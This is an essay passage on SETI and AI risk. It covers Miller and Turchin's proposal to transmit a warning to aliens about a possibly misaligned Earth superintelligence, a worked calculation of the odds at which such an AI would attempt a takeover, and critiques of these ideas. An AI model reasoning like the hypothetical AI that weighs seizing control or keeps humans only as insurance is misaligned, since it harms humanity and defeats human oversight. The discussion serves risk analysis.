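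People have used the comparison to support opposite policies. An essay in Nautilus argues that if humans may be unable to control their own AI, an extraterrestrial AI could be more dangerous than biological aliens, so people should be careful about transmitting. An opinion piece in Daily Maverick (2024) argues that humans need a general AI of their own, because otherwise they would have no defence against an alien one. This agrees with Turchin's view that a civilisation is most vulnerable before it has advanced AI. But an AI would protect people only if they could control it, and building one they couldn't control would create the same danger on Earth.

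### Earth as the dangerous sender

In November 2025 Miller and Turchin proposed transmitting a warning about Earth. They expect that a misaligned superintelligence built here would try to spread through the universe as fast as possible by sending malicious messages, which travel faster than ships. While humans still control the transmitters, they could advise other civilisations never to run or build anything from an Earth message until those civilisations have somehow verified that no hostile AI controls the planet.

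Much of *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* concerns how a warning meant to protect aliens would affect the AI itself. If warned civilisations refuse to run its programs, the AI will expand more slowly and so gain less by seizing control of the Earth. Miller and Turchin claim only that this would make a takeover slightly less likely.

Suppose the AI values cooperating with humans at 50, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at zero. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If the warning reduces the value of success to 90, the threshold rises to about 56 per cent. If the value falls only to 99, the threshold is 50.5 per cent. An AI that is 90 per cent sure of success would go ahead unless the value of success fell below about 56.

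The warning probably can't reduce the prize by that much, because the AI could still send ships. In an example from Miller and Turchin's defence of the idea in the comments, the ships travel at 90 per cent of the speed of light, and a civilisation in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, would have about 280,000 years to prepare after the warning. At 99 per cent it would have about 25,000. This could matter a great deal to the civilisation, but an AI that plans to use the universe for billions of years would lose little from the delay unless it gave its targets time to defeat it.

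The warning could also include a rule that recipients should treat an AI better if it has treated its makers well. Humans would promise to do the same for any AI that comes from elsewhere. An AI that takes over the Earth would then have a reason to keep humans alive and give them decent lives. This works only if the AI thinks it likely that powerful aliens have understood the rule and will apply it. Those aliens would also need to find out how humans had fared, but the AI would control the planet's transmitters.

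Aiming messages at distant stars would prolong the AI's uncertainty, since it couldn't be sure that nobody had heard until a reply could have arrived, which would take five million years for Andromeda. This uncertainty gives a cautious AI some reason not to destroy humans while it waits, though it could keep a few alive as insurance and still take everything else.

Miller and Turchin admit two drawbacks. If humans later build an aligned AI, aliens who received the warning may distrust everything it sends. Campaigning for the project would also seem strange to most people and could damage the credibility of those who warn about AI. One reader suggested polling the public, astronomers and congressional staff before going ahead. Turchin answered that years of discussion would not produce agreement and that someone with a private transmitter could send the warning alone, which is another example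 of the unilateralist's curse.

They dismiss the danger of revealing Earth's position with the usual argument that signs of life here are already visible from a distance. They add that by the time anyone could respond, we would almost certainly have a superintelligence far better able to defend us. This second argument contradicts the reason for the project, which is that the superintelligence may be our enemy.

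### Who could hear the warning?

Readers also doubted that the signal would be strong enough, and one asked whether receivers in Andromeda would need an antenna the size of a solar system. They would need a dish between about 140 and 560 kilometres across. At 10 bits a second, a transmitter like the old Arecibo radar could reach a square kilometre of antenna about 20,000 light years away if the receiver were nearly perfect, or 5,000 if it were only as quiet as the best on Earth. The range for Andromeda follows because the necessary area grows with the square of the distance. At that distance the beam would be about 1,000 light years wide and would probably take in millions of stars.

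Someone would still have to build such a dish and point it at the Earth at the right moment. Turchin argues that advanced civilisations may have far larger receivers, perhaps the size of the structures some people imagine around whole stars. But a civilisation that can build those has probably already dealt with superintelligence, or consists of it. Young civilisations like ours most need the warning and are the least likely to hear it from another galaxy.

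Turchin answers that the message could also ask for help, and that publicly exposing a future AI as possibly misaligned would give it more reason to behave well. But if the main aim is to influence an AI on Earth, that AI can do the same calculations about dishes and distances. If it thinks anyone is unlikely to have heard the message, the transmission should affect it less.

The content would be hard to convey too. Miller and Turchin suggest using the language CosmicOS. A reader asked whether physicists who had never seen it could decipher it. Turchin knew of no test, but pointed out that human hackers had broken much more complex codes. The reader replied that code-breakers already know the hidden text will make sense to them. A warning also depends on ideas such as malice, trust and verification, which have no formula. And because CosmicOS teaches its readers through programs, aliens might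 have to run code from Earth before they could understand a warning against doing so.

One commenter feared that the warning might give the idea of artificial minds to aliens who had never thought of it. A hostile sender could also transmit the same warning to gain trust, so careful receivers couldn't be sure what it meant.

Miller and Turchin say that their message would at a minimum become part of a future AI's training data, but a text on the internet can do that more cheaply, without a transmitter. Turchin had already set out practical reasons for an AI not to exterminate humanity in an open letter, *Message to Any Future AI* (2017). In *Epistle to the successor*, Chakrabarti (2025) updates a similar letter that Miller, Yampolskiy and others wrote in 2023, and tries to give reasons for preserving humanity that don't assume humans matter most. Nobody knows whether such letters would influence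 an AI, but they don't reveal anything to aliens.

### Are these fears really about us?

Rebecca Charbonneau, a historian of science at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory, thinks people project their own worries onto aliens. In *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (2024), she traces this habit to SETI's beginnings in the Cold War. At a US–Soviet conference in 1971, the astronomer James Elliot proposed exploding the two countries' nuclear arsenals far from Earth as a signal to other worlds. Scientists who lived with the threat of nuclear war also wondered whether civilisations usually destroy themselves soon after they invent radio.

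The Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky warned in 1965 that creating artificial intelligent beings might bring a fatal crisis for a civilisation. In 2023, Yudkowsky likened building superhuman AI to meeting an advanced alien civilisation. Charbonneau observes that SETI scientists expect to find AI in space now that AI worries many people, while others plan to look for industrial pollution on distant planets. Charbonneau concludes that we know nothing about alien intelligence, and that the threats we imagine come mostly from how our own society uses technology.

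Her history is convincing, and it should reduce confidence in any claim about what aliens want, whether hopeful or frightening. Frank Drake expected aliens to give us vast libraries and compared the result to the Renaissance, which is also a projection of human history.

But the origin of a fear doesn't settle whether it is justified. People in the 1960s thought about nuclear war because they lived among real nuclear weapons. Some of the arguments about messages also don't depend on human history. Radio signals would travel faster than ships regardless of who sent them, and a message that gets its receivers to repeat it would spread whether or not anybody meant harm. Charbonneau's criticism is most damaging to estimates based on human behaviour, such as Caballero's count of invasions.

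It also works less well against fears about AI on Earth, because researchers can run an AI system thousands of times and compare its behaviour with what they feared. Nobody can observe an alien mind to correct what people project onto it.

### AI in the search itself

According to Charbonneau, the Breakthrough Listen programme already uses AI to search for signals in hundreds of hours of data from telescopes such as the one at Green Bank. Software that sorts signals in this way shouldn't add much to the danger of a harmful message, because it takes in measurements of radio waves and scores how interesting they look. To fool it, a sender would have to know how it had learned to sort signals, much as Leech's aliens would have had to know the layout of a computer's memory. If the sender succeeded, astronomers would most likely look at the wrong signal or miss the right one.

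The danger could grow if people gave a recorded message to an AI agent that can write and run programs. An agent told to decode the message might build a simulated machine and run the sender's code on it as an ordinary step, before any person had decided whether that was wise. Such agents could also make decoding cheap enough for many more groups to attempt. The limits that protect human researchers would still help, but someone would have to set them before the agent started.
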